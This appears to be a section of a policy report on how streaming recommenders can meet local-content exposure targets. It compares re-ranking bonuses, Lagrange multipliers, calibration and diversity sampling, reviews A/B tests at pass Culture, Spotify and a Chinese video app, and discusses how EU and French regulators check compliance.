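To get local works into the ordinary rows, the simplest method is to add a constant b to their scores before sorting:

adjusted score = predicted score + b, if the work is local

This takes one line of code and the same labels. On Anna's page, the result moves in jumps:

| Bonus | Slots of the local works | Local exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | 3 and 5 | 30.1% |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 2 and 5 | 34.5% |
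| 0.10 to 0.15 | 2 and 4 | 36.0% |
| 0.15 to 0.20 | 1 and 4 | 48.5% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | 1 and 3 | 50.9% |
| Above 0.30 | 1 and 2 | 55.3% |

No bonus produces 40%. An engineer who has to reach it would choose something like 0.16 and get 48.5%.

That bonus is right only for the model it was tuned on. Suppose the company retrains the model to predict minutes instead of plays, and every score doubles. Anna's order of preference stays the same, but the bonus of 0.16 is now half as large relative to the scores. The local works drop to slots 2 and 5, with 34.5% of the exposure, and the service breaks the rule. If the scores had halved instead, local works would have taken the top two slots.

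The bonus also changes the data for the next round of training. If the extra impressions bring local works new fans, the works' predicted scores rise and the old bonus overshoots the target. If people ignore most of those impressions, the scores may fall and the bonus becomes too small. A company that updates its models every few weeks would have to retune the bonus each time, separately for every screen and market.

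*Multinomial blending* avoids the problem by never comparing local scores with foreign ones. As *Ranking Across Different Content Types* (2024) describes it, the software picks a content type at random for each slot, using probabilities the company sets, and then takes the best remaining work of that type. If every slot has a 40% chance of being local and there are enough local works, they get 40% of the exposure on average, whatever the scale of the scores or the regulator's position weights. The drawback is that every user gets the same average share. The method also ignores how close the scores are, so a weak local work is just as likely to be put first as a strong one.

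### The price of exposure

A better method takes the target as given and looks for the most relevant page that meets it. If w is the weight of a slot, r is the relevance of the work in it, and ℓ is 1 for a local work and 0 for any other, the problem is to

maximize Σ w × r, subject to Σ (w × ℓ) / Σ w ≥ 40%

With one fixed list, Anna's local works need a combined weight of 1.18. Slots 2 and 3 add up to only 1.13, so a local work has to go first. The best such list is Local A, Foreign A, Foreign B, Foreign C, Local B. Its predicted relevance is 1.367, which is 4.3% lower than before, and its local exposure is 47%, well above the required share.

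Anna opens the app many times, though, and the service can alternate between two lists:

| List | How often | Local exposure | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign A, Local A, Foreign B, Local B, Foreign C | 68% | 36.0% | 1.418 |
| Local A, Foreign A, Foreign B, Local B, Foreign C | 32% | 48.5% | 1.363 |
| Average | | 40.0% | 1.400 |

The loss is now 2.0%, less than half as much, because the service no longer overshoots. To find the right mix, the computer fills in a table with the probability of each work appearing in each slot. This is a linear program, a standard kind of problem that computers solve efficiently. A theorem guarantees that any such table can be split into a mix of ordinary lists. *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings* (2018) introduced this approach, which guarantees that the service meets the target on average over many draws. A single visit may still fall short, as it does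 when the service shows the 36% list.

The same mathematics gives the cost of the rule. Engineers can remove the constraint and instead pay the software a price, λ, for every unit of exposure it gives to local works. It then maximizes

Σ w × (r + λℓ) − λ × 40% × Σ w

The last term is the same for every list, so sorting by r + λℓ gives the best list. This is the fixed bonus again, except that the target now determines its size. For Anna, λ is 0.15. With that bonus, Local A ties with Foreign A at 0.60, and the two lists in the mix are the two ways of breaking the tie.

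The number λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, is the predicted relevance lost for each extra unit of exposure given to local works. Moving from the first list to the second gives local works 0.369 more units and lowers relevance by 0.055, so λ is 0.055 / 0.369 = 0.15. Raising the floor from 40% to 41% would lose another 0.3% of predicted relevance. λ rises with the target. It is zero up to 30%, since local works get that much exposure anyway, and 0.20 just above 48.5%. A regulator who asked companies for λ would learn how much a slightly higher target would reduce relevance, at least by each company's own predictions.

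### Letting the bonus correct itself

A service can't solve the whole problem in advance, because it doesn't know who will open the app tomorrow. De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, explain a simple way round this, borrowed from the engineering of thermostats and similar devices. The software keeps count of the exposure it has delivered and sets the bonus in proportion to the shortfall:

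bonus = γ × (local exposure due so far − local exposure delivered so far), or zero if local works are ahead

The constant γ sets how strongly the bonus reacts. With γ = 0.1 and Anna's five works, the first two lists get little or no bonus and stay at 30%. The shortfall builds up, and by the tenth list the bonus has passed 0.15 and puts Local A first. After that, the bonus stays around 0.15 and the ranking alternates between the two lists in the table in roughly the right proportions, without anyone solving the linear program. This happens because, as De Pasquale and colleagues show, the rule is equivalent to a standard procedure for finding λ step by step.

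This also corrects the drift. If retraining doubles every score, the shortfall grows until the bonus reaches 0.30 and the local share returns to 40%. The service always stays slightly behind the target, by about one and a half units of exposure in the original example, but this is negligible over thousands of lists.

*Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems* (Moor, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea within a single list at Spotify. The recommender picks songs one at a time, and each pick changes the scores for the next slot. After each pick, the software lowers the bonus for songs in a designated group if the pick came from that group and raises it if not. It tends to place designated songs early, then choose by relevance alone once it has met the target.

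Spotify tested this on about a million users in more than 150 countries, re-ranking 600,000 personalized playlists. Compared with the unmodified system, a fixed bonus raised the designated songs' share of streams by 3.60%, and an adaptive bonus raised it by 5.44%. Skips rose by 0.42% and 0.16% respectively, and total listening time did not fall under the adaptive version. Moor and colleagues do not disclose which songs were designated, "for sensitivity reasons". But the method only needs a value for each song, so it could just as easily use a French-language label. The experiment is strong evidence that a target of this kind is technically practical for a large music service.

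### When a floor promotes the wrong works

A minimum-exposure rule applies whether or not anyone wants the works it promotes. This matters little when one minimum covers all local works, since the software will pick the most appealing ones. It matters more when each creator or small category has its own minimum.

De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with three creators and 210 users, each of whom gets one recommendation. The first creator appeals strongly to 200 of the users. The second appeals strongly to the other 10 and moderately to 100 of those 200, and the third appeals to almost nobody. Creators tend to leave the platform if they get less than about 10% of the exposure. Ranking by relevance gives the second creator under 5%, so that creator would probably leave, and the 10 users would lose their favourite.

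A floor of 10% for every creator prevents that, but it also sends 21 users to the third creator, whom hardly anyone likes. In this example, the rule lowers predicted relevance by 12.9%, and more than three quarters of that loss comes from sending users to the third creator. The alternative is a floor on "opportunity", meaning exposure in proportion to how relevant each creator is to users. If that floor is set high enough to keep the second creator at 10%, predicted relevance falls by only 3.1%.

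The second rule is weaker than it first appears because it relies on the company's model to determine what is relevant. That model tends to underrate works with few plays, which are the works cultural policy is most often meant to help. De Pasquale and colleagues also point out that a creator with little demand today may be the only source of a viewpoint, or may improve with support. A floor on opportunity suits a region with many competing musicians, but a floor on plain exposure is probably safer for a language with three film-makers.

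*FARE* (2026), on recommending financial content, boosts groups that are behind their target and penalizes those that are ahead. When a cultural rule sets only a floor, there is no reason to hold back a local hit, so the bonus should fall to zero once the floor is met, without becoming a penalty.

### Every list, every user or the average

The wording of the floor determines who sees the local works. Suppose the service has a second user, Ben, who likes local music. The foreign works score the same for Ben as for Anna, but the local ones score 0.65 and 0.55. With no intervention, they take slots 1 and 3 and get 51% of the exposure. The same 40% floor can then mean three different things:

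| The floor applies to | Anna's local exposure | Ben's local exposure | Relevance Anna loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every list | 47% | 51% | 4.3% |
| Each user, over a month | 40% | 51% | 2.0% |
| The average of all users | 30% | 51% | None |

The average of 30% and 51% is already above 40%, so the service can comply with the third version without changing its recommendations. If the average did fall short, the software would add local works where they reduced relevance least, mostly for people like Ben. Averaging across users therefore sacrifices the least relevance of any of the rules, but it is also the worst at reaching people who never come across local works.

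Engineers have often wanted that concentration. *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) proposed promoting under-represented providers more strongly to users who tolerate variety. In *Who Pays?*, Farastu, Mattei and Burke (2022) ask whether this is fair to those users, whose recommendations lose more relevance as a result. They also suggest that people could avoid the promoted items by pretending to have narrow tastes, which would shift more of those items to everyone else. Few listeners are likely to do this, since a false profile would worsen their other recommendations too.

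A minimum share of local items in every list spreads the burden evenly, but Farastu and colleagues warn that it could alienate users. If a less relevant item always turns up, people may learn to ignore it. The company's logs would then show that it was meeting the target, even though users were ignoring the local items. Farastu and colleagues describe a compromise from other research that caps how much relevance any one user can lose.

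A floor for each user over a period seems the best fit for a goal such as making sure teenagers hear some French. It reaches Anna but gives up half as much as a floor in every list, and it lets the service choose moments when she is more receptive. The period should not be too long, though, because over a year a service could give Anna most of her French songs in the week of Québec's national holiday and almost none in the other 51. The company also has to keep a running count for every user, and someone who opens the app twice a month may not see enough lists to reach the floor.

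### Matching a target mix

Calibrated re-ranking aims at a mix of works instead of a minimum. The usual version chooses the list that maximizes

(1 − c) × total relevance − c × distance from the target mix

where the distance is normally the Kullback-Leibler divergence and c, between 0 and 1, sets how much calibration counts. Checking every possible list would take far too long, so the software builds one greedily. It starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds whichever work improves the formula most. According to *Calibrated Recommendations*, researchers most often let it choose from the 100 most relevant candidates. A longer shortlist gives it more local works to choose from but allows less relevant ones in.

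The software needs a category for every work and a target mix for every user. It can handle many categories at once, such as French, English and Cree, whereas setting a separate floor for each category would require a multiplier for each one.

But the formula doesn't guarantee that local works will get their target share of exposure. With a target of 40% local and c = 0.5, the greedy method orders Anna's works as Foreign A, Local A, Foreign B, Foreign C, Local B, which gives local works 34.5% of the exposure. Raising c almost to 1 increases that share only to 36%. The basic distance counts works without regard to position, and since two of the five works are local, any order of the five matches the target exactly. A regulator whose target concerns exposure would have to require a version that weights positions.

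Spotify already uses calibration to divide its home page between music and podcasts. *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* (Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, deployed in March 2025, that sets the target mix with a neural network rather than from past listening. The network learns which mix is most likely to lead each user to play something, given the time of day, the device and other circumstances. In 1.5% of cases the system tries a different mix to keep learning. Compared with targets based on the previous 90 days of listening, it raised the rate at which podcast impressions led to plays by 36.6%, and total listening time by 1.28%.

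The system would suit a cultural target well, but the company would have to fix the share of local works in the mix and let the network learn only the rest. The network keeps whichever mix earns the most plays, so if it also learned the local share, it would recommend local works only as far as they serve engagement, which the service already does.

### Sampling for variety

The pass Culture app for young people in France tried a different technique called a *determinantal point process*. It picks a set of works at random, but favours sets whose members are both relevant and unlike one another. Each work is represented by a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow, and similar works point in similar directions. The chance of picking a set is proportional to

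(product of the relevance scores)² × (volume spanned by the arrows)²

Two arrows pointing almost the same way span very little, so near-duplicates rarely appear together. For two works with arrows of length 1, the second factor is 1 minus the square of their similarity. Take two foreign thrillers with scores of 0.60 and 0.50 and a similarity of 0.9, and compare them with the first thriller plus a local documentary that scores 0.30 and has a similarity of 0.2:

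- Two thrillers: (0.60 × 0.50)² × (1 − 0.9²) = 0.017
- Thriller and documentary: (0.60 × 0.30)² × (1 − 0.2²) = 0.031

The second pair is 1.8 times as likely, even though the documentary's score is much lower.

Ibrahim and colleagues used the method to narrow the offers that the app retrieves for each user. Software turned each offer's title and description into the numbers the method uses, so the method needs no labels for origin or language. This is useful where labels are poor. Because the choice is random, a user who refreshes the page gets a different set, and the service collects data on more of its catalogue. In a live trial, the method made recommendations more varied but lowered the click rate.

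The method doesn't distinguish local works from others, so it is a poor way to meet a local target. It would treat a Québec thriller and an American one with a similar description as near-duplicates and seldom show them together, but it wouldn't favor a Québec documentary over a Korean one. It would be more useful as a second step. For example, after another method has reserved ten places in a list for local songs, this one can keep those songs from being too similar.

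### Guaranteed trials for new works

These methods do little for a new work with no plays, because they all start from its predicted relevance. A service can instead guarantee each new local work a certain number of impressions before ranking it as usual. To do this, the service needs the work's release date as well as its local label.

For the opening section's invented film, which people play 10% of the times they see it, that might take 600 impressions. With the same cautious blending as before, the film's estimated rate after n impressions is (0.10n + 20) / (n + 1,000), which reaches the hit series' 5% when n is 600.

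A trial of 600 impressions loses no plays if the film is that good. If the film is typical, with a rate of 2%, showing it instead of the series loses 600 × 3% = 18 plays. A service that gave the same trial to 1,000 typical new works a month would lose 18,000 plays a month, which is very little for a large company but a lot for a small one.

The impressions also have to reach suitable people. If a documentary gets a 10% rate from enthusiasts and 1% from everyone else, and one user in ten is an enthusiast, a trial on random users gives a rate of 1.9%. The system would then estimate, with more confidence than before the trial, that the film is slightly worse than average, and would rank it low. The service therefore has to guess the right audience from the synopsis, the cast or the artist's earlier work.

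Commercial systems already ration extra exposure in a similar way. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a recommender that chooses which exploratory items to give more visibility, subject to limits on their number and a minimum level of sales revenue. To save time, the live version makes a yes-or-no decision about extra exposure for each item. A cultural rule would set the minimum on exposure instead of revenue.

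### Changing what the model learns

The deepest change is to the training itself. A model normally learns by reducing its prediction error. Engineers can add a second term, so that it reduces

prediction error + λ × (local exposure missing from the target)

The model then learns to score local works higher wherever that least harms its predictions, and the service can sort by score without a bonus. *Residual-Controlled Multiplier Learning for Stochastic Constrained Decision-Making* (2026) trains a ranking model in roughly this way, with a limit on the gap in exposure between two groups of items. Training adjusts the model in small steps, but exposure in a real list jumps when two works swap places, so the method uses a smoothed version of exposure during training. Each adjustment also uses only a small batch of data, which makes the measured gap noisy, so training uses a stricter limit than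 the one the model has to meet afterwards.

*Equity by Design?* (2026) describes two ways to enforce a minimum exposure for each producer, one with multipliers and one with penalties alone. A penalty that grows with the square of the shortfall is easy to program, but it barely punishes small shortfalls. If the penalty were 1.5 times the squared shortfall in Anna's example, exposure would stop rising at 38.3%, below the floor, because a little more exposure would reduce relevance by exactly as much as it reduced the penalty. A multiplier avoids this because it keeps rising until the floor is met.

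Changing the training is probably the wrong choice for most cultural rules. Moor and colleagues note that retraining a large model is expensive, and a company must do it whenever the objective or the facts about the items change. If a regulator raises the target or corrects a thousand labels, a company can update a re-ranker at once. Training also makes the target part of the model, so a company that lets users opt out would need a second model for them. And a model that meets the target on last month's training data may miss it with this month's users.

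A newer option lies in between. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Amazon Music that alters a trained model's internal calculations as it runs, without retraining it. The method finds the direction in those calculations that corresponds to popularity, then pushes each user's recommendations along it, towards hits or towards obscure songs, by an amount meant to match the popularity of what that user already plays. Engineers might be able to find a similar direction for language or origin, but the paper does not test that.

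### Where to put the step

A re-ranker can only reorder the items that the retrieval stage returns. If a list of 50 songs should include ten in French, but only six of the 200 retrieved candidates are French, no ranking bonus can supply the other four. *FARE* discusses earlier research that brings under-represented items into the candidate set for this reason. A service could do the same by running a second search restricted to French songs and adding the results. Moor and colleagues found that re-ranking a finished list could not raise the share of designated products very far in shopping data where those products were a small part of the catalogue.

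Later steps can also undo this work. The pass Culture app sorts its offers by popularity after sampling them for variety, so the sampling affects which offers appear but not their order. Higley and colleagues found that published methods for reducing bias, improving fairness and adding diversity are hard to combine, because many act on the same stage of the system or have conflicting goals.

A self-correcting bonus should therefore be based on a count of the local works on the finished screen. If a popularity sort or a paid promotion pushes local works down, the shortfall grows and the bonus rises to compensate. This works only if the later steps still use the adjusted scores to some extent. The bonus would have no effect on a final sort by popularity alone.

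## Testing the effect on audiences and creators

When engineers report that a re-ranker's target lowers relevance by 2%, that figure is a forecast from the same model that ranks the works. To find out how people respond, a service has to run a field experiment, often called an A/B test. It divides its users at random, changes the recommendations for one group and compares what the groups do. When the French pass Culture app tested its method for varying recommendations this way, it lost far more clicks than forecast.

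### The pass Culture experiment

By August 2024, 84% of French 18-year-olds had registered for the pass Culture, but bookings were concentrated on books and cinema. Theatre, dance, circus and museums accounted for very few. The novelty score that the app's team reports to the culture ministry is made up as follows:

| New to the user | Points |
|---|---|
| Category | 2.5 |
| Type of venue | 2 |
| Subcategory | 1 |
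| Venue | 0.5 |
| Genre | 0.5 |

A circus ticket could earn the full 6.5 points for someone who has only booked novels, while another manga from a manga reader's usual bookshop would earn none.

Ibrahim and colleagues compared three versions of the home page for ten days. The first used the existing recommender. The second used a determinantal point process, the sampling method described in the previous section, to pick offers that were both varied and close to the user's predicted interests. The third sampled for variety alone, but still from the 1,000 offers the app had retrieved for that user.

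| | Existing version | Variety and predicted interest | Variety alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 137,188 | 132,063 | 131,458 |
| Click rate | 0.54% | 0.34% | 0.29% |
| Average novelty score of offers shown | 3.13 | 3.51 | 3.59 |

The second version lowered the click rate by 37% and raised the novelty score by 12%. The third lowered the click rate by 46% and raised the score by 15%, so dropping predicted interest reduced clicks much further but added very little novelty.

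The team had first tested all three versions offline, on the records of 10,000 users. In that test, relevance fell by only 24% and 27%, and novelty rose by 23% and 26%. The offline test measured relevance by how closely offers matched users in the model, which differs from the chance of a click. The users in its sample were also mostly active ones. That probably explains why the existing version's novelty score was 2.76 offline and 3.13 live, since more offers count as new for people who have done little on the app. A service could therefore raise its novelty score just by signing up new members.

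The live test probably changed the popularity of the offers shown as well as their variety. The existing version sorts the retrieved offers by popularity and shows up to 60, whereas the other two sample 60 first and then sort them, so they probably leave out many of the most popular offers. This could explain some of the lost clicks. A fourth group shown a random 60 of the same 1,000 offers would have helped to separate the effect of variety from that of popularity.

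### Novelty shown and novelty clicked

The score covers only what the app shows, and Ibrahim and colleagues do not report how novel the clicked offers were. The following estimate is not in their paper. It assumes that people clicked on offers just as novel, on average, as the ones they saw. For every 100,000 impressions:

- Existing version: 540 clicks × 3.132 points = 1,691
- Variety and predicted interest: 340 × 3.512 = 1,194, or 29% less
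- Variety alone: 290 × 3.590 = 1,041, or 38% less

On this assumption, the two new versions showed users more novelty but got them to click on less of it.

The assumption could easily be wrong. Suppose users of the existing version mostly clicked on familiar things, and their clicks averaged only 2 points. The total would then be 1,080, and the second version would score higher if its clicks were as novel as its offers. *Algorithms vs. Peers* (2025) describes a field experiment in which the novelty of what people were shown did diverge from the novelty of what they engaged with. Algorithms showed people less novel content than their peers shared with them, but what people engaged with was more novel.

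The app's team could settle this from its own records by scoring every offer that users in each group clicked on or booked. Bookings would be better evidence, since clicking on an opera takes no commitment. The team should also count bookings per user, because a click rate doesn't show whether people opened the app more or less often.

Even booking data from ten days could not show that anyone's taste had changed, because many users will not book anything in that time and a single booking doesn't establish a habit. Over a longer period, the novelty score could fall because the policy was working. Once a teenager has tried the theatre, another play no longer earns the 2.5 points for a new category, so a teenager who started going regularly would lower the average.

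A better test would run for several months, then give every group the same recommender and compare their later bookings. It should analyze bookings that start with a search separately, because the recommender also learns during the test and may keep recommending plays to people who clicked on one. A test on music would also need time. Jérôme Payette of APEM told the CRTC that a discoverability rule would take years to change market share, because tastes develop slowly and people choose most of their listening themselves.

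A short test could also miss a benefit to the service. Zielnicki and colleagues cite research that links more varied consumption to higher long-run satisfaction. This is a correlation, though, and it may arise because satisfied users explore more.

### Tests in music, video and news

Other services have added variety without losing engagement. Engineers at Facebook gave a video recommender information about how varied its recommendations were, but still trained it to predict engagement. *CAViaR* (2023) reports that engagement rose by 1.7% and daily activity by 1.6%. The model added variety only where a lack of it would have reduced engagement.

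*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz and Aral, 2020) reports an experiment at Spotify in which personalized podcast recommendations raised streams by 28.90%. The variety of podcasts that each person played fell by 11.51%, while variety across all users rose by 5.96%. More podcasts reached listeners, but what people listened to overlapped less. The experiment also seems to have affected streams from parts of the app that it had not changed, which suggests that recommendations influence what people choose for themselves.

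These two tests show how much variety a company would choose for its own reasons. A public target involves a trade-off only when it requires more variety than that, as pass Culture's did. Spotify's test of an adaptive bonus for designated songs, which did not reduce total listening time, is a better guide to the effects of a mild target. The pass Culture team tested only two levels of variety, both high, and plans to vary the weight on predicted interest. Testing several intermediate levels would show the ministry how many clicks are lost for each gain in novelty.

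Public broadcasters have the clearest reason to run such tests, but published figures from them are hard to find. According to *Diversity of What?* (2024), few have built recommenders that reflect diversity as a public value, partly because journalistic values fit poorly with the usual metrics. Higley and colleagues note that live tests are comparatively rare in news recommendation research generally. Large commercial platforms publish test results, but their papers often give them only a paragraph or two, according to *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025), a case study of the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. Companies also have more reason to publish successes than failures, so the published gains are probably better than the typical result.

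### Can promotion hurt a work abroad?

Streaming companies also object that a rule could harm the works it promotes. While Parliament was considering the Online Streaming Act, YouTube argued that if it had to show Canadian videos to people with no interest in them, many would skip or dislike them. Its software would treat those reactions as evidence of low quality or poor relevance and recommend the videos less around the world. Geist (2022) added that the loss of exposure would occur abroad, because the rule would keep the videos on Canadian screens.

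That would matter a great deal to Canadian creators. *A Note on Bill C-10* (Patell, 2021), written for YouTube, states that over 90% of the watch time of Canadian content came from outside Canada. Spotify told the CRTC that 92% of the royalties from Canadian artists' music come from foreign digital markets. The CRTC's discoverability policy covers both domestic and global audiences.

Some invented numbers show when the harm would occur. A recommender shows a new Québec video 1,000 times to likely fans, and 5% watch it. A rule then adds 4,000 impressions for people chosen without regard to taste, of whom 1% watch. With the same cautious blending as in the opening section, the software estimates the video's appeal as follows:

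- Without the rule: (50 + 20) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 3.5%
- With the rule: (50 + 40 + 20) / (5,000 + 1,000) ≈ 1.8%

The video's estimated rate falls from 5%, well above the typical 2%, to slightly below 2%. For an established video with a million impressions and the same initial rate, even 40,000 extra impressions would lower the estimate only to 4.8%. The objection is therefore most serious for new works.

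But the estimate falls only if people respond to the extra impressions at a lower rate than the 3.5% the software already expected. If the service found an audience in which 6% watched, the estimate would rise to 5.2%, and the rule would improve the video's ranking.

For the harm to spread abroad, the software must also use Canadian reactions to predict foreign ones. YouTube says on a help page that its home page ranking considers, among other factors, how well a video has satisfied "similar viewers", so a bored viewer in Toronto should have little effect on what a fan in Lyon sees. A new video is more vulnerable because few similar viewers have seen it, and the software may have to rely on reactions from everyone.

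A service can reduce the harm by giving promoted impressions less weight in training. YouTube already separates paid promotion in this way. Its page on Promote, a tool that creators use to buy advertising for their videos, explains that organic recommendations depend on how a video performs when the service recommends it organically, not when it runs as an ad (YouTube applies this to whole channels as well). If each promoted impression had a weight of a, between 0 and 1, the estimate for the Québec video would be

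(50 + 40a + 20) / (2,000 + 4,000a)

A weight of 0.1 gives 3.1%, and a weight of 0 restores the original 3.5%. To find out which impressions the rule caused, the service can sort each list again without the bonus and see which works drop out.

If the software ignored promoted impressions, it would also learn nothing from good responses. The video that 6% of its new audience watched would stay at 3.5%. It would be better to compare each response with the normal rate for that audience and position. If the same people watch only 0.5% of other unfamiliar videos in that slot, a 1% rate is encouraging.

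### What a sleep campaign showed

YouTube gave no measurement of the effect it described. An experiment on a large Chinese short-video app comes fairly close to testing the first half of the mechanism, in which the software learns from promotion to recommend similar works less. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a week-long campaign in 2022 of videos in which 28 celebrities urged people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the app added a fixed bonus to the videos' scores for a random 10% of users, and stopped adding it once a user had received one of the videos.

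The campaign backfired, but in the opposite way to what YouTube had predicted. Among 200,000 users the researchers followed, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group than in the control group. Celebrity entertainment's share of recommendations rose by 1.46% during the campaign and was still 0.58% higher on average over the eight weeks after the bonus ended. Luo and colleagues conclude that the software had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and that the campaign provided the data to correct this.

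An effect this large is somewhat doubtful. It implies that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received a reminder because of the campaign, though each got only one boosted video. Luo and colleagues checked whether the videos had simply worked as advertising for celebrity content, and they think this is unlikely to explain the whole pattern but cannot rule it out. Celebrities also have broader appeal than most local documentaries.

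Still, the experiment is consistent with YouTube's objection. Promotion produces new data, which helps a work the software has underrated and hurts one it has rated correctly or too highly. Whether a rule would backfire therefore depends partly on whether the software had underrated the promoted works and on how well the service chooses their new audience.

The experiment did not cover recommendations in other countries. An ordinary A/B test would be a poor way to study them because both groups of users share a model that learns from everyone's behaviour, so the treatment partly affects the control group too. Luo and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their own results. A company could instead divide eligible Canadian videos at random, promote half of them within Canada and compare how often it recommends each half abroad. The CRTC could ask for such a test before it accepts or dismisses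 the objection.

### Which local creators gain

A rule can raise the total for local works while helping only a few artists. To fill a local slot, a re-ranker normally picks the local work with the highest predicted score, which tends to favour artists whom many people already play. The result might look like this on an invented service with 1,000 local artists:

| | Monthly plays before | Monthly plays after |
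|---|---|---|
| 10 stars | 80,000 | 92,000 |
| 90 other established artists | 18,000 | 19,000 |
| 900 new artists | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Total | 100,000 | 113,000 |

Local plays rise by 13%, but nine in ten artists gain nothing. That may be acceptable if the aim is for teenagers to hear songs in French, since a hit song meets that aim as well as a new artist's first release, but it would be a failure if the aim is to help new musicians build a career.

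Nordicity reports that about 120,000 new tracks reach Spotify every day, that a small group of top artists gets much of the listening, and that barriers are rising for emerging and mid-tier creators. Technical progress in recommender systems may not help new musicians on its own, since Aridor and colleagues found that at Netflix it mainly helped moderately popular titles.

Better information about new works seems more promising. *Progressive Semantic Residual Quantization for Multimodal-Joint Interest Modeling in Music Recommendation* (2025) describes a test that gave richer data about songs and users' interests to the ranking model of a music service with tens of millions of daily users. Song saves rose by 2.81% overall. For tracks less than 30 days old, the chance of a save rose by 5.98% and listening time rose by 3.05%. These figures do not establish that new artists benefited, because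 a new track can come from an established artist.

Spotify says its Discovery Mode is for artists of every size, because they pay for it out of royalties and need no upfront marketing budget. When the CRTC's chairperson asked how many emerging artists used it, Spotify did not give a number. Paperwork could also favour established companies. YouTube warned that having to prove each video is Canadian would favour large media companies, which have the staff to do it.

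Promoting one group of local works can also take attention from another. In the Chinese experiment, music's share of recommendations fell by about 1% as the software recommended more games, anime and celebrity entertainment. If a service promotes Québec dramas, those dramas may take some slots from Québec documentaries. A test should measure gains and losses for local works by genre, language and previous popularity, and count how many artists gained. It should also follow new artists for some weeks after the promotion ends, to see whether listeners return to them.

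## Checking that a service complies

Suppose a service reports that works in French received 10% of its impressions in Québec in October. To check this, the regulator needs a record of what a representative group of users saw that month, including each work's position. It also needs the company's list of French works and its rule for when a work counts as shown. Opening the app isn't enough, because an inspector would see only one screen, arranged for one person at one moment, which could have no French works or ten even if the claim were true.

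Such a record can come from four places:

| Source | What it can prove | Main cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | What the company says it did, by its own definitions | Little for the regulator | The company picks the metric and the period |
| The company's logs | What the service sent to each user, and in which position | Engineers, secure access and privacy safeguards | Logs may count works that never reached the visible part of the screen |
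| Test accounts | What the service showed those accounts | Staff to build viewing histories and label works | The accounts may not resemble real users |
| Data donated by users | What real people were shown | Recruiting volunteers and recording their screens, which is hard on a television | Volunteers may not resemble other users |

### Counting catalogues

Even for catalogue quotas, which are simpler to check, official reports have been a poor guide to compliance in the EU. Member states told the European Commission that European works made up 63% of on-demand catalogues on average in 2020 and 64% in 2021, well above the required 30%. But their figures covered only 41% of the services that had to comply in 2020 and 37% in 2021, and most of those covered were smaller local services. A study for the Commission counted the titles on 1,062 services in February 2023 and found an average of 35%.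 The dates and methods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from the services missing from the reports.

Monitoring varied widely between countries in 2020 and 2021. The Netherlands collected data every year and made random checks in between, and Spain sometimes inspected companies on site. Greece, Ireland, Latvia and Malta had no monitoring system for on-demand services. The maximum fine was €40,000 in Czechia and €10,000 in Slovakia, while Bulgaria had no penalty for breaking these rules. Paying such a fine would probably cost a large international service less than changing its catalogue.

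The European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that collects data on film and television, makes its own count of European titles in video-on-demand catalogues. *Film and TV content in TVOD, SVOD and FOD catalogues* (Grece, 2025) explains the method. The Observatory takes catalogues from JustWatch, a search engine for streaming titles, and matches each title with its country of production. It uses only the first country listed, so it can misclassify some co-productions. In June 2025, 32% of the titles in the catalogues were European.

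Services vary widely around that average. In February 2025, 534 of the 1,172 catalogues (46%) in Grece and Tran's *Promotion of European works* had a European share of 30% or less. Some of these services may be exempt, so this is not a count of breaches. The Commission's 2023 study also found some large services far below the quota, with Disney+ at 12% and Apple TV+ at 14% in Italy and Ireland. A national authority would still have to apply its own definitions and exemptions before it could call either figure a violation.

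These rules may soon change. The European Commission (2025) included them in its evaluation of the directive, and the Media Board (2026), which brings together the EU's national media regulators, has called for a revision.

### From checklists to visibility scores

Prominence is harder to check, so inspectors have often just looked for particular features. For the Commission's study, mystery shoppers visited the most popular subscription services in 15 member states. They found a section for European or national works on 40% of home pages overall, on 86% of Netflix's and on none of Mubi's. Yet among services present in several countries, Mubi had the largest share of European works, at 64% in Italy. A service that is mostly European has little use for a "European films" row, so checking for one unfairly counts against it.

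Counting promotional spots is a better way to check compliance. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2022) examined the home pages of 54 pay-per-view services in nine countries and found that European works had 32% of the spots. But ten films had 69% of the spots given to European films, which the overall share does not show.

France's regulator, Arcom, has gone further by checking every year whether services have met their spending duties. For 2021, Arcom (2023) found that all the foreign subscription services had met their overall obligation, although it noted some shortfalls on narrower ones. Orange's on-demand service had spent too little on works originally in French. Deciding which services to check also took time, because the 2021 decree applies only to services above a certain audience share, and Arcom had no tool for measuring that share until 2023.

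The 2024 *Étude relative à la mise en œuvre du décret SMAD*, by Arcom and France's national film agency, the CNC, examined whether services displayed the French programmes they had helped to fund. A consulting firm recorded three home pages on 13 Fridays between October 2023 and March 2024, using profiles with no viewing history. It scored each appearance of a programme from 0 to 100, with higher scores for larger images and for positions nearer the top of the page or the start of a row. A programme with a score of at least 50 counted as easy to reach.

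| | Netflix | Prime Video | Disney+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| French programmes followed | 26 | 29 | 6 |
| Never seen on the home page | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Reached a score of 50 at least once | 8 | 29 | 6 |
| Average score of those that appeared | 26 | 64 | 39 |
| Height of the page in pixels, 22 March 2024 | 8,042 | 41,007 | 7,167 |

Prime Video's higher scores are weak evidence that it treats French programmes much better than Netflix does, because the scale runs from the top of each page to the bottom and Prime Video's page was five times as long (last row). If the score falls evenly down the page, a programme with a score of 50 on Prime Video was about 20,000 pixels down, more than twice the length of Netflix's page. Prime Video also cut its page to less than a fifth of its usual number of images for three months of the study, probably to test a new design. A programme that stayed in the same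 place could have lost points because the page was shorter.

The study also added up each programme's scores over the 13 days. On average, the French programmes' totals were nearly three times those of other titles on Netflix's home page, and nearly seven times on the other two services. This is encouraging, but services promote their own recent productions from any country. Comparing the programmes with foreign series that the same service commissioned around the same time would show whether being French made a difference.

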